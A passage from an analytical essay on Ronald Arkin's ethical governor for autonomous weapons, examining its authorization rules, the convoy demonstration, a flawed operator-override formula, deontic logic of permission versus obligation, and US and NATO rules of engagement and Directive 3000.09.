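The commander might never hear about the truck, because the pseudocode has the robot report and replan when a prohibition stops it, but includes only a general instruction to report status at the end when an authorization is missing. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner write that when the governor suppresses an attack, it should notify the robot's planning software and advise the operator of the constraint involved. That works well for a prohibition, because a particular rule stopped the shot. When authorization is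 missing, every obligating constraint was false, and the commander would not learn much from a list of them all. A message such as "enemy truck seen, no order covers it" would be more useful, because the commander could then issue one.

If an obligating constraint is true, the governor turns to proportionality, which here means choosing a weapon and an aiming point that keep harm to civilians within a set limit. In the 2009 pseudocode, the instruction to engage comes directly after this step, although the group explains that the governor blocks the attack if it finds no acceptable option. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner's version adds the missing branch, so the robot does not engage if it cannot achieve proportionality, even when an order requires the shot.

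The governor recomputes the evidence and retests the constraints in every cycle in which the controller proposes an action. If the truck is travelling in a convoy when the controller first proposes an attack, and then turns off alone, the software no longer detects a convoy in the next cycle. The obligation is then false, and the governor blocks the attack. The rechecking covers the facts mentioned in the order, but not whether the commander still wants convoys attacked, because the order stays in memory until somebody changes it.

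### Four uses of "military necessity"

Arkin's group uses the term "military necessity" in four places in the governor, and it does a different job in each.

The loop runs only if military necessity exists, so the robot may not consider any lethal action without it. Military necessity is a yes-or-no input, and the software has no procedure for determining it. If a commander wrongly enters "yes", no later step in the loop checks the entry.

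Arkin and colleagues also use necessity to justify the obligating constraints. They write that a lethal action should be obligatory "in the context of the mission (military necessity)", and they call obligating constraints the "sole justification" for lethal force by the robot. In this sense, an attack is necessary if the mission requires it. This use of necessity makes authorization a condition of firing, but one could object that a commander can demand a pointless attack.

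"Military necessity" is also one of the labels for a constraint's classification field, along with "proportionality", "discrimination", "principle of double intention" and "other". The label helps the software process constraints in order. It does not affect whether an obligation is true, so a constraint labelled "military necessity" has no special authority.

Finally, necessity is a number from 1 to 5 that expresses a target's priority. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner relate it to how important neutralizing the target is to the goals of the mission. The number determines how much harm to civilians and their property the robot may cause. The prototype used this table, with values that the designers made up for the demonstration:

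| Military necessity of the target | Most collateral damage the robot may cause |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 (highest) | High |

Levels 3 and 4 have the same effect, so the five levels give only four different limits. At level 5, the table allows even high collateral damage, but the prohibitions still apply.

These are different uses of necessity. The first is as a ground for obligating constraints, which keeps the robot from firing without an order, and the second is as a priority number, which lets the robot cause more civilian harm as it rises. Neither use settles whether killing a particular person is needed when capture would do, which is the question in Section IX of the Red Cross guidance, because a target can have priority 5 and still be easy to capture.

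The priority also weakens a safeguard outside the governor. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner describe an "ethical adaptor" that keeps a running score called guilt, though they explain that the robot doesn't feel anything. The score rises when operators criticize the robot or when a strike does more damage than the software predicted. As the score passes each threshold, the adaptor switches off more weapons, starting with the most destructive. Once the score reaches its maximum, the robot may not fire again until people have reviewed the mission, regardless of its obligating constraints.

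In one simulated mission, the software predicted no harm to civilians, but the bomb killed two civilians and badly damaged a building. The adaptor added 0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75 points to a score whose maximum was 100. Of the sum in brackets, only 2 points came from the deaths, while 50 came from exceeding the number of civilian deaths that the target's necessity allowed and 25 from exceeding the allowed damage to buildings. If the target's priority had been high enough to allow the same harm, the strike would have added 1.5 points. The weights are placeholders, but under this design a commander who assigns a high priority relaxes both the limit before the strike and the penalty after it.

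### The convoy between the hospital and the taxi

In one of the prototype's two demonstrations, a simulated aircraft carrying four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs flies a set route through an area with two kill zones. The area has no known high-priority targets, so the group assigns the mission a military necessity of 2. At that level, the table permits low collateral damage but forbids medium.

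The aircraft identifies an enemy convoy inside the second kill zone. There is a hospital to the west, an apartment building full of people to the north, and a parked taxi to the south. The controller proposes an attack, as it does whenever it identifies an enemy. The governor finds that the proposal violates no prohibition. It then finds a true obligating constraint, which calls for the robot to engage enemy convoys, and moves on to choosing a weapon.

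The designers had given each weapon hypothetical figures for its effect on a convoy of two to four vehicles:

| Weapon | Chance of neutralizing the convoy | Radius of harm to civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 1 foot |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 20 feet |
| GBU-12 bomb | 90% | 2,000 feet |

The search begins with the most effective weapon, the GBU-12. The software tries different release positions, rejects any that would violate a prohibition, such as one where the blast would damage the hospital, and finds the remaining one that would do the least harm. If even that position would do more harm than the target's priority justifies, the software moves to a less effective weapon and searches again. If no weapon has an acceptable release position, the governor blocks the attack.

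In the demonstration, the software finds a position for the GBU-12 that damages neither the hospital nor the apartment building, but it cannot avoid the taxi. It classifies the possible death of the people inside the taxi as acceptably low collateral damage and permits the aircraft to drop the bomb.

Arkin's group presents this as an application of the principle of double intention, which the philosopher Michael Walzer proposed. Under that principle, an attacker must not only avoid aiming at civilians but also try to reduce civilian deaths, even at some sacrifice. The search follows this only partly. It minimizes harm among the release positions for one weapon and stops as soon as that weapon gives an acceptable result, so it doesn't check whether a Hellfire might have spared the taxi. By the designers' figures, four Hellfires would have about a 59% chance of neutralizing the convoy, if the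 chances were independent. That is well short of 90%. A commander might accept the difference to save a taxi driver, but the software doesn't offer that choice.

The group is also inconsistent about how important the convoy is. It describes the military necessity as relatively low, with a value of 2, when setting up the demonstrations, but as moderate when explaining the strike. If moderate meant level 3, medium collateral damage would have been permissible too. The aircraft found an option with low damage, so the inconsistency does not change the outcome here, but on a more crowded street it could determine whether the robot drops the bomb.

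### What the demonstrations leave untested

The group based the other demonstration loosely on a 2006 news report that American forces had declined to bomb Taliban fighters at a funeral. The aircraft detects enemy soldiers gathered in a cemetery inside the other kill zone, and the controller proposes an attack. The governor blocks the attack because the landmark prohibition applies, and sends the reason to the planning software.

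A governor with no authorization requirement would have behaved the same way in both cases, holding fire at the cemetery because of the prohibition and bombing the convoy because no prohibition applied. Neither demonstration shows the robot holding fire solely because it lacked an authorization, the only case where the requirement changes what the robot does.

The requirement could still work, since the algorithm includes it explicitly and the instruction is simple enough that the programmers probably implemented it correctly. But the demonstrations give no evidence about how often such cases would come up, or whether a commander would regret not taking the shots it prevented.

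The prototype also uses prohibitions to impose some limits that one might expect authorizations to impose. It enforces kill zones through a prohibition, taken from the rules of engagement, on engaging enemy units outside the mission's boundaries, rather than through an authorization to fire inside them. If somebody has entered that prohibition, even a robot that needs no authorization would not be permitted to fire on a truck outside the zones. In this mission the authorization requirement matters mainly for enemies inside the zones who are not on the list of targets.

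### An override that can turn a stop into permission

Arkin and colleagues let a human reverse the governor's decision in either direction. To make the robot fire when the governor refuses, two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior, should have to send coded authorizations. To stop the robot from firing, the operator can act alone and at once from the console, as with an emergency stop.

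They calculate the final value of permission-to-fire with a function called exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The inputs are the governor's decision and the operator's override:

| Governor's decision | Operator's override | Final permission-to-fire | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | False | False | The robot cannot fire |
| False | True | True | The robot can fire against the governor's decision |
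| True | False | True | The robot can fire |
| True | True | False | The operator has stopped the robot |

Each row looks reasonable on its own, but together they give a single override signal two opposite effects. The signal reverses the governor's current decision, so it prevents firing if the governor has permitted it and permits firing if the governor has not. An operator who presses a stop button, however, means "do not fire".

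Suppose the governor allows an attack on the convoy, and the operator notices a school bus approaching and presses stop. The governor's decision and the operator's override are now both true, so permission-to-fire is false. A minute later the vehicles split up, and the obligation to engage a convoy no longer applies. The governor rechecks its evidence and changes its decision to false. If the override is still set, only one input is true, so permission-to-fire becomes true and the robot's weapons are enabled, even though the governor no longer allows the attack and the operator has pressed stop.

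The same thing happens if the enemy soldiers surrender after the operator presses stop. The surrender triggers a prohibition, which makes the governor's decision false, and the override then changes it to true. The controller would still have to propose a shot before the robot fired, but in the demonstrations it proposed an attack on every enemy it identified.

An operator could also cause the failure by taking an extra step to stop an attack. Arkin and colleagues allow an operator who stops an attack to remove the obligating constraints behind it. If the operator sets the override and then removes every obligating constraint that was true, the governor's decision becomes false and the override turns it into permission to fire.

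The two-key procedure might catch this, depending on when the software checks for the two authorizations. If it checks every time a change would enable the weapons against the governor's decision, the missing authorizations would keep the robot from firing. If it checks only when somebody sets the override, the check would pass, because the operator set the override as a stop, which doesn't require a second person. Arkin and colleagues do not specify when the software checks, and the software they demonstrated covered the steps before a mission rather than overrides during one.

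It is easy to remove the hazard by giving the two commands separate signals. A stop signal would mean only "do not fire", and an enable signal, which would require two people, would mean only "fire despite the governor". The formula becomes:

permission-to-fire = (governor's decision OR enable) AND NOT stop

| Governor's decision | Enable | Stop | Final permission-to-fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | Off | Off | False |
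| True | Off | Off | True |
| True or false | On | Off | True |
| True or false | On or off | On | False |

While the stop is on, permission-to-fire stays false, regardless of changes to the convoy, the bus or the order. When the operator releases the stop, the governor's current decision applies again. In the surrender case, the robot would still hold fire after the release unless two people had deliberately enabled the shot.

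This is probably what Arkin and colleagues intended. They write that the operator should be able to set permission-to-fire to false, which is safer than reversing its current value. They also suggest that it may be wise to leave out the power to make the robot fire against the governor's decision. The formula would then be even simpler, because the robot could fire only if the governor allowed it and nobody had pressed stop. No human command could substitute for a missing authorization, although a commander could still write a new order.

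### Arkin's later work for DARPA

Arkin has more recently returned to the subject with funding from DARPA, the American military's research agency. DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts under its ASIMOV program, which aims to measure how ethically difficult a military task is and how ready an autonomous system is to perform it. DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values* describes adherence to the commander's intent as a key part of the program.

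Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, in *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, propose a score for such weapons that uses an integer to represent compliance with the laws of war. Zero means the proposed use is illegal, 1 means it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it, and higher numbers mean it improves on that minimum. Optional letters mark abilities that go beyond what the law requires, such as deliberately reducing harm to civilians.

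The DARPA-funded paper reuses the convoy scenario, with the same hospital, apartment building and taxi. The aircraft is again authorized to attack groups of soldiers, small convoys and tanks inside designated kill zones. The paper says the laws of war contain prohibitions, permissions and obligations that engineers could formalize. But it does not restate the rule that an obligation must be true before the robot may fire, and a weapon gets no credit under any of the paper's letters for having such a rule.

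Its definition of military necessity is also looser than the one behind the governor. Arkin and colleagues now define necessity as the existence of a military advantage to be gained by using force. Destroying the lone truck could offer an advantage even though nobody had ordered it. A weapon limited only by prohibitions might therefore satisfy this definition and receive a legal score of 1, unless its rules of engagement, which the paper also requires it to follow, called for an order.

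The safest reading is that the requirement remains part of the governor's design, and that the newer scoring system doesn't include it or rule it out. The paper is about how to evaluate weapons that other people may have designed, and it refers readers to Arkin's 2009 book for a fuller discussion of the law and the convoy, so it isn't good evidence that Arkin has abandoned the requirement.

Arkin and colleagues plan to simulate many variants of one mission and score what the weapon does in each. This method could provide the test that the prototype never had. One variant could replace the convoy with a single army truck, far from any hospital or taxi, and leave the orders unchanged. If the governor works as designed, it would hold fire on the truck, whereas a weapon limited only by prohibitions would not.

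## Must the authorization be an obligation, or would a permission do?

Suppose the commander remembers the trucks after all and adds a line to the robot's orders: "You may attack enemy army trucks in this district." This is a permission, so a soldier who read it could fire on the truck or let it pass. Arkin's robot fires only when an obligation applies, so if a programmer encoded the line as a permission, the robot would hold fire on a target its commander had approved.

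Rules of engagement contain permissive measures, which set out what force troops may use. In his 2007 report, Arkin deliberately turns these permissions into what he calls "the stronger version of obligated". If a commander permits a robot to attack enemy trucks in a district, the robot's memory then holds an instruction to attack every one it identifies, which the commander never wrote. Arkin and colleagues warn that badly worded or badly conveyed rules of engagement have often contributed to needless deaths and violations of the laws of war. Turning "may" into "must" alters an order substantially, so it needs a good reason.

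### Two meanings of "permitted"

Deontic logic usually starts with obligation and defines the other terms from it. If O(a) means that act a is obligatory, the standard definitions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) gives them, amount to this:

- a is forbidden if not doing a is obligatory: F(a) = O(not a)
- a is permitted if it is not forbidden: P(a) = not O(not a)

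Every obligatory act is also permitted, but a permitted act need not be obligatory. Under these definitions, every act is obligatory, optional or forbidden, so they have no category for an act that the authorities never considered. Real legal systems have gaps where no rule addresses an act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a website storing people's search data before any law dealt with the practice. The commander's original orders had the same kind of gap because they did not mention trucks.

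In *Norm and Action* (1963), the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright handled gaps by distinguishing two kinds of permission. An act is weakly permitted if no norm forbids it. It is strongly permitted if a norm also covers it, which roughly means an authority has considered the act and decided to allow it. Attacking the truck was only weakly permitted under the original orders, but the new line makes it strongly permitted.

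In *Normative Systems* (1971), the legal philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin used the distinction to examine the old maxim that whatever is not forbidden is permitted. If "permitted" means weakly permitted, the maxim is true but empty, because it means only that what is not forbidden is not forbidden. If "permitted" means strongly permitted, the maxim means that someone has granted permission for everything the prohibitions leave out, which is false wherever there is a gap. An engineer therefore can't use the maxim to prove that a robot may shoot at whatever its prohibitions miss, and someone has to decide how to treat the gaps.

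A closure rule settles whether an act is allowed when no explicit rule covers it. In such cases, the robot may fire under the prohibition-only design but not under Arkin's. For a design based on strong permission, the cautious closure rule would forbid any lethal act without explicit permission.

The word "lethal" is essential because a default that bans only lethal acts always leaves the robot something it may do. Suppose the rule covered every act, and the commander had granted nothing about the truck. Firing on it and holding fire would both be forbidden, because nobody had permitted either. By the definitions above, a ban on holding fire is an obligation to fire, so the robot would break the rule whatever it did.

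The closure rule also gives strong permission its practical effect. If a robot had only prohibitions, the commander's new line about trucks would change nothing, because the robot could already fire on them. When firing is prohibited by default, the line creates an exception.

The record in the robot's memory is different from the permission itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with the sentence "You may park here for one hour", which can create a permission when an official says it but only reports one when a passerby does. The robot's record is like the passerby's report. If a technician typed it in without a commander's approval, the software would find a record of a permission that nobody had granted.

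### A strong permission passes the same test

A designer could replace the obligating constraints in Arkin's formula for permission-to-fire with permitting constraints and keep everything else. The prototype's rule that enemy convoys must be engaged would become a rule that they may be engaged. The software would test the same condition against the same evidence and get the same result.

The safeguard would still work if the authorization were a permission instead of an obligation. A robot with no permitting constraints in memory could not fire at anything, and a robot with permission to attack only convoys could not fire on a lone truck. The prohibitions would still override any order.

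Inside the governor, obligations already work much like permissions. If the controller never proposed an attack on the convoy, the duty to attack it would go unmet, and no step in the governor's procedure would detect the failure. Arkin and colleagues' wording also suggests this reading. They want the operator's screen to list "all obligations authorizing the use of lethal force", and they value transparency about what the system "is permitted to achieve".

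Their claim that "Permissibility alone is inadequate" sums up the case for requiring authorization well if permissibility means weak permission, where no rule forbids the shot. But strong permission also meets that objection, and they go from weak permission to obligation without considering it.

Assuming that the laws of war do not protect the trucks, the three designs compare as follows:

| The commander's order about enemy trucks | Prohibition-only design | Design that requires a permission | Design that requires an obligation |
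|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of trucks | May fire | May not fire | May not fire |
| "You may attack them" | May fire | May fire | May not fire |
| "You must attack them" | May fire | May fire | May fire |
| "You must not attack them" | May not fire | May not fire | May not fire |

Requiring an obligation instead of a permission changes the result only when the commander has written "may". If the programmer leaves that wording alone, the obligation-based robot is more cautious than its commander. Arkin's conversion changes "may" to "must", which removes the extra caution.

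### What an obligation adds

If a robot may use lethal force only when it is obligated to, every shot it considers is either required or forbidden. This is an advantage in a machine, because a permission leaves open whether to fire. A soldier would settle that by judgment, but a robot's controller follows whatever rule its engineers gave it. The controller in Arkin's demonstrations proposed an attack on every enemy it identified. With that controller, "You may attack trucks" would have the same effect as "You must attack trucks", even though no commander had decided that every truck should be attacked.

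The best argument for Arkin's choice of an obligation is that a human decides beforehand that every target meeting the description should be attacked, and the software doesn't pick among them. A more selective controller could be worse, because it might attack only some of the permitted trucks, on grounds that no commander had approved or could reconstruct afterwards.

The drawback of requiring an obligation is that holding fire becomes a breach of duty. By the definitions above, if attacking the truck is obligatory, not attacking it is forbidden. An aircraft that identified an enemy truck and flew past would have disobeyed its orders, even if the truck was empty and heading away from the front. Engineers who tested the robot against its obligations would have to count the flypast as a failure, and might adjust the controller to attack more readily. If the orders only permitted the attack,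 flying past would comply with them.

If the authorization is an obligation, showing mercy also becomes a breach of duty. Deontic logicians call an act supererogatory when it goes beyond what duty requires, as when someone returns a borrowed car on time and also buys its owner dinner. A pilot who spares a lawful target whose death would achieve little might also be going beyond duty, but only if the pilot was permitted rather than obliged to kill the target.

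Removing the machine's discretion therefore removes both the choice of whom to shoot and the choice of whether to refrain. Only the first can directly cause a wrongful killing. Refraining can also lead to deaths, for example if the truck was carrying shells, but a commander who fears this can write "must" for that truck and "may" for the others.

### When two obligations conflict

Two obligations can conflict, but two permissions can't, because nobody has to act on a permission. Suppose the aircraft is under an order to engage all enemy convoys, has one bomb left, and identifies two convoys, one in each kill zone. It has a duty to attack each convoy but cannot attack both.

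Arkin's formula doesn't detect the problem because it requires only one true obligation for each proposed shot. The governor would let the aircraft bomb whichever convoy the controller proposed, if the strike passed the other checks, and the duty to attack the other convoy would go unmet. The governor uses the targets' priority numbers to limit civilian harm, not to rank one convoy above another.

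Adding "while weapons remain" to the order would excuse the robot once its bomb was gone, but would not settle which convoy to attack. If both convoys were permitted but not required targets, the robot would comply with its orders by attacking either or neither. The commander might still prefer one and could send that priority separately.

Direct contradictions can do more damage, depending on the logic. Suppose one officer's order says that the robot must attack a convoy and another's says that it must not. Standard deontic logic allows the following steps:

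1. The robot must attack the convoy.
2. So it must either attack the convoy or attack the village, because attacking the convoy would make that statement true.
3. It must not attack the convoy.
4. So it must attack the village, because that is the only way left to satisfy steps 2 and 3 together.

Any target could take the village's place in this proof. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, once two obligations contradict each other in this logic, everything becomes obligatory. Logicians call this deontic explosion and have developed weaker logics to avoid it. The same steps would also prove that the robot must not attack the village, so a governor that derived its prohibitions this way would never permit a shot. If it derived only its obligations this way, it would have an authorization for any target.

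The prototype avoids the logical explosion because it tests the condition in each record separately and does not derive new obligations from old ones. Arkin told Robohub that much of the group's work relied on first-order predicate logic, a standard logic for statements about objects and their properties. He credited Selmer Bringsjord with applying deontic logic to robot ethics. The simpler logic is a good choice here. If the two officers' orders reached the prototype as an obligation and a prohibition, the prohibition would take precedence and the robot would hold fire.

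The governor's obligations are weaker than the word "must" suggests, because prohibitions override them. Philosophers distinguish a prima facie obligation, which something more important can override, from an obligation that holds all things considered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch when their own child starts choking. The promise is still a reason to go, but taking the child to hospital is more important. An order to attack a convoy is like the lunch promise, since either a prohibition or the governor's limit on civilian harm can override it.

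### Do the laws of war ever require anyone to kill?

The laws of war contain many duties to act. Armies must care for the wounded, accept surrenders and take feasible precautions before an attack. Under Additional Protocol I, they must also give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. None of these duties requires a soldier to kill.

The closest thing to an obligation to kill is probably a commander's duty to stop subordinates from committing war crimes. An officer who found soldiers massacring prisoners might have to shoot one of the soldiers to end it. Even then, the duty is to stop the massacre, and the officer would fulfill that duty without killing anyone if shouting worked.

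The obligation to kill therefore comes from orders, as it does in Arkin's design. Orders can create a duty. American standing rules of engagement, for example, give unit commanders an obligation as well as a right to defend their units, though commanders can sometimes do so without killing. But a duty to obey covers only lawful orders, and Arkin and colleagues say that a robot should refuse unethical ones.

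Arkin's group ties obligation to military necessity, which suggests that the mission's purpose might create the obligation instead. An example from the philosopher John Horty shows why this is too quick. A gambler with $5 can keep it or bet it, and if he bets, he will either win another $5 or lose everything. The best outcome is to win, which requires betting, but it doesn't follow that the gambler ought to bet.

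An attack is a gamble of this kind. The best outcome might be that the robot destroys the convoy without hurting anyone in the nearby taxi, and it can achieve this only by attacking. But the attack might also miss the convoy and kill the taxi driver. To get from "it would be best if the convoy were destroyed" to "the robot must attack the convoy", someone has to weigh the risks and decide to accept them. Horty's critics dispute what the example shows about deontic logic in general, but the practical point doesn't depend on that dispute.

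If the robot's obligation to kill comes only from orders, commanders are free to leave room for capture and warning. In the earlier example, an enemy soldier is washing in a stream, and a friendly platoon is close enough to take him prisoner safely. Arkin's procedure provides for capture by friendly forces only if the target has surrendered or is wounded. This soldier has not surrendered and is not wounded, so an obligation to engage enemy soldiers in the valley would require the robot to shoot him. A permission would let it hold fire and radio the platoon.

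The same applies to warnings. If an armed robot guarding a harbor is ordered to engage any boat that crosses a line, a warning that gives the boat time to turn back delays an attack that the robot is obliged to make. Under an obligation, every alternative to shooting needs its own exception in the order. A careful drafter would write "warn first, then engage if the boat keeps coming", but if the drafter forgets, the robot can warn the boat without disobeying only if the order permits it to engage rather than obliging it to.

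A permission lets the robot hold fire without violating its orders, but it helps in these cases only if engineers build a controller that looks for alternatives to attacking. A controller that attacks whenever it may would shoot the soldier in the stream whether the attack was permitted or obligatory.

Arkin and colleagues also say that to escape personal responsibility, a soldier at the Nuremberg trials had to show not only that he had followed orders, but that he believed the act was permissible and the only morally reasonable one available. They think a robot could satisfy these conditions fairly easily, because people can inspect its memory. But an obligation to attack stored in memory doesn't make attacking the only reasonable option, and there is plainly another option when the platoon is standing by the stream.

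### How well a permission serves Arkin's reasons

Arkin and colleagues want mission constraints to define "exactly what constitutes an acceptable action". A strong permission can do this just as well as an obligation. "You may attack convoys of two to four enemy vehicles inside the second kill zone" describes the targets as precisely as it would with "must" in place of "may". The word "acceptable" also fits a permission better, since an act can be acceptable without being required.

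The cautious default comes from the closure rule, so it doesn't depend on obligation either. When an order covers the target, an obligation is less cautious than a permission, because a robot that held its fire would be disobeying.

Responsibility is the only reason to somewhat prefer an obligation. Arkin and colleagues propose that the operator inspect every obligating constraint before a mission and tick a box to accept each one. The operator could accept permissions in the same way, and investigators could trace them to the same person. But after a wrongful killing, a commander who had written "may" instead of "must" could argue that the robot was free to hold fire and that the software made the choice.

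That advantage is small, and a designer can get most of it another way. The person who approves the controller's rule for using permissions could sign for that rule, so that a named human is responsible for the choice to fire as well as for the permission. If nobody is willing to sign for the rule, the robot shouldn't be allowed to choose whether to fire.

A designer could also store the task and the authority to fire as separate records. The robot's planning software would read the task, which is to stop convoys from reaching the front, and the governor would read the authority, which specifies the convoys the robot may attack in doing so. A commander who wanted every convoy destroyed would issue both. If someone gave the robot a task but forgot the authority, it would hold fire and report that it could not carry out the task by force. If someone gave it the authority but no task, it could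 fly past a convoy without disobeying an order.

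## Who issues authorizations to use force, and who answers for them?

If a robot's authority to fire is a separate record, someone has to be entitled to write it. Armies differ in who may authorize human soldiers to use force, and those differences affect how much requiring authorization would accomplish in a robot.

### What commanders may do without asking

The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (2009), a drafting guide from the International Institute of Humanitarian Law, treats rules of engagement as a way to authorize force, limit it, or both. It gives planners a list of numbered rules, many with blanks for the place, the target or the kind of force. A headquarters picks the rules it needs and fills in the blanks.

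NATO's rules work similarly. Under the alliance's policy, MC 362/1, a prohibition is an order not to do something, while a permission lets commanders take a particular action if they think the mission calls for it. The North Atlantic Council, where the member governments sit, approves the rules for each operation. Commanders must ask their superiors for any permission they need but don't have, so an officer with permission to attack only artillery would have to request another before attacking the truck. Self-defence falls under national law instead.

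The American default is the reverse. Under the standing rules of engagement that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued in 2005, commanders may use any lawful weapon or tactic to accomplish their mission unless a higher authority has restricted it. The exceptions are a few weapons and tactics that need top-level approval. An American officer who came across the truck during a war could normally attack it without asking anyone.

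But even in the American system, a senior authority must declare the enemy's army a hostile force before troops may attack its members on sight. Until then, they may generally shoot only in response to a hostile act or a show of hostile intent.

The two systems therefore differ mainly in how much a single authorization covers. If a programmer translated the American declaration faithfully, the robot's memory would hold one constraint covering the whole enemy army, including the truck, and the authorization requirement would stop almost nothing. Arkin's design, which the US Army funded, is better suited to the way NATO drafts authorizations.

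### Free, tight and hold

Air defence crews have a default that their commander can change by radio. *Countering Air and Missile Threats*, a US joint doctrine publication, uses three settings, which NATO forces share:

| Weapon control status | What the crew may fire at | An aircraft nobody can identify |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | Anything not identified as friendly | May fire |
| Weapons tight | Only aircraft identified as hostile | May not fire |
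| Weapons hold | Nothing, except in self-defence or on a formal order | May not fire |

Weapons free resembles the prohibition-only design, because the crew may fire unless it has a reason not to. Weapons hold is closest to Arkin's design, because the crew waits for an order. Under weapons tight, the crew must know that an aircraft is hostile but doesn't need an order covering that aircraft. The robot has already identified the truck as the enemy's, so it could fire under weapons tight.

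A senior air defence commander sets the weapons control status for a region, and local commanders may tighten it for their own units but not loosen it. There are several settings because a mistake can do more harm at some times than at others. When only the enemy is flying, weapons free endangers few friendly forces, but it could be disastrous an hour later when friendly aircraft are returning. Arkin's governor has no comparable setting, so a commander can loosen it only by writing broader obligations.

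The exception for self-defence can override any weapons control setting. On 23 March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. According to the British military inquiry, the system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, and the soldiers fired in self-defence. Because they fired for that reason, even weapons hold would have allowed the shot.

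A robot doesn't need this exception, since it doesn't have to protect itself. However, Arkin and colleagues leave room for it to defend human soldiers under attack. If a drafter wrote that rule loosely, a robot could repeat the Patriot crew's mistake while defending those soldiers.

### How a target gets approved

For planned attacks, American forces authorize particular targets. Under the doctrine in *Joint Targeting*, units and intelligence staff nominate targets, analysts check the intelligence behind each nomination, and other staff check that an attack would be lawful and serve the commander's objectives. The joint force commander or a delegate then approves a ranked list of targets.

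Two other lists limit what forces may hit. The no-strike list contains hospitals, places of worship and other protected objects. The restricted target list contains lawful targets that forces may attack only under stated conditions, such as at night or with a small bomb. Forces need the agreement of the headquarters that set those conditions to go beyond them.

These lists correspond fairly well to the governor's constraints. A no-strike entry is a prohibition, an approved target is an authorization, and a restricted target is an authorization with conditions. Before anyone bombs an approved target, a separate order must assign an aircraft, a weapon and a time.

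The truck would probably never reach the approved list because it can move. For targets found too late to include in the plan, the doctrine has a faster procedure called dynamic targeting. A pilot who spots the truck can radio an officer with authority to approve the attack and may get an answer within minutes, whereas Arkin's robot continues its mission without asking for approval.

An officer's approval of a target means less if software also nominated the target and the officer cannot independently check the nomination. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defense bill would address this by directing the Pentagon to extend its policy on autonomous weapons to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) goes further, arguing that the software that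 selects targets should itself count as a weapon system.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

That policy is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. President Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June, so the deadline was 3 September. It is unclear whether the department met that deadline, and what follows describes the 2023 version.

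Autonomous weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The people who authorize, direct or operate them must take appropriate care and follow the laws of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. These requirements don't call for a human to approve each shot or for an order to cover each target. If the applicable rules of engagement are permissive, a robot constrained only by prohibitions could comply.

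Nobody has officially defined "appropriate levels". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) cites a 2016 American statement to the United Nations as the source of the Pentagon's reasoning that the right level depends on the setting. That is sensible, since a ship's gun shooting down missiles over open sea needs less supervision than a drone over a town, but it gives an investigator little basis for holding a commander accountable afterwards.

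The directive is much more specific about who approves a weapon. Three senior officials, including the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, must approve most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before forces use them. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the department to limit these waivers and noted that the directive does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones.

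Semi-autonomous weapons are generally exempt from this review. They may engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The directive's examples of such groups are a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. Just Security takes these examples to suggest that a class such as "any armored vehicle" might be too broad. On that reading, Arkin's aircraft would count as fully autonomous if ordered to engage enemy convoys, because the operator approves a description and the software finds targets that match it.

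The Council on Foreign Relations describes the memorandum of June 2026 as placing accountability for AI in the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. But the sentence in the memorandum that keeps commanders "responsible and accountable" refers to obligations about free speech, surveillance and privacy, and does not assign blame when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong person.

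Written policy also has to reach the people building the weapons. In October 2026, a congressional watchdog reported that Pentagon projects with AI capabilities, including weapons, do not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The projects it surveyed included target-recognition software.

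### Five steps before a mission

Arkin's group wanted a named person to accept each authorization before the robot left the ground. Their tool for this is the responsibility advisor, which they partly built into MissionLab. It takes the operator through five steps:

1. The operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of their latest training. The software checks these against a server that stands in for a military network.
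2. The operator selects a mission from a library that a commander has already approved.
3. The software displays the mission's obligations in plain language, one at a time, and the operator must accept each. After each one, it shows related cases from the news and the laws that applied to them.
4. The software displays any prohibitions that have changed or been added since the operator's training, and the operator must accept these too.
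5. The operator types their name to accept responsibility for the mission. The software then passes the obligations and prohibitions to the governor.

Arkin and colleagues want the explanations of the obligations to cover how someone established military necessity, how the robot will recognize a combatant, and how it will keep its response proportionate. An operator who absorbed all this would know a good deal about what the robot might do. The operator would also have a chance to catch a badly drafted order, such as one to attack "all vehicles" instead of "all enemy army vehicles".

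The steps give the operator no way to narrow an obligation. An operator who dislikes one of the six obligations must either accept it or refuse to fly a mission that their own commander has approved, which a soldier may find hard to do.

Step 4 also has a gap. The screen shows new or different prohibitions, so if someone had deleted the rule protecting cemeteries, the operator might see nothing unusual. The advisor should list deletions too.

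Other people besides the operator ought to answer for a bad order. Arkin and colleagues also assign responsibility to whoever writes the rules of engagement and whoever translates them into code, and they say that developers must take responsibility for each constraint they add. But the operator is the one who types a name on the last screen. If a translator had turned "may" into "must", the operator would have signed for that change without ever seeing the original rule.

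### What happens if the operator does nothing

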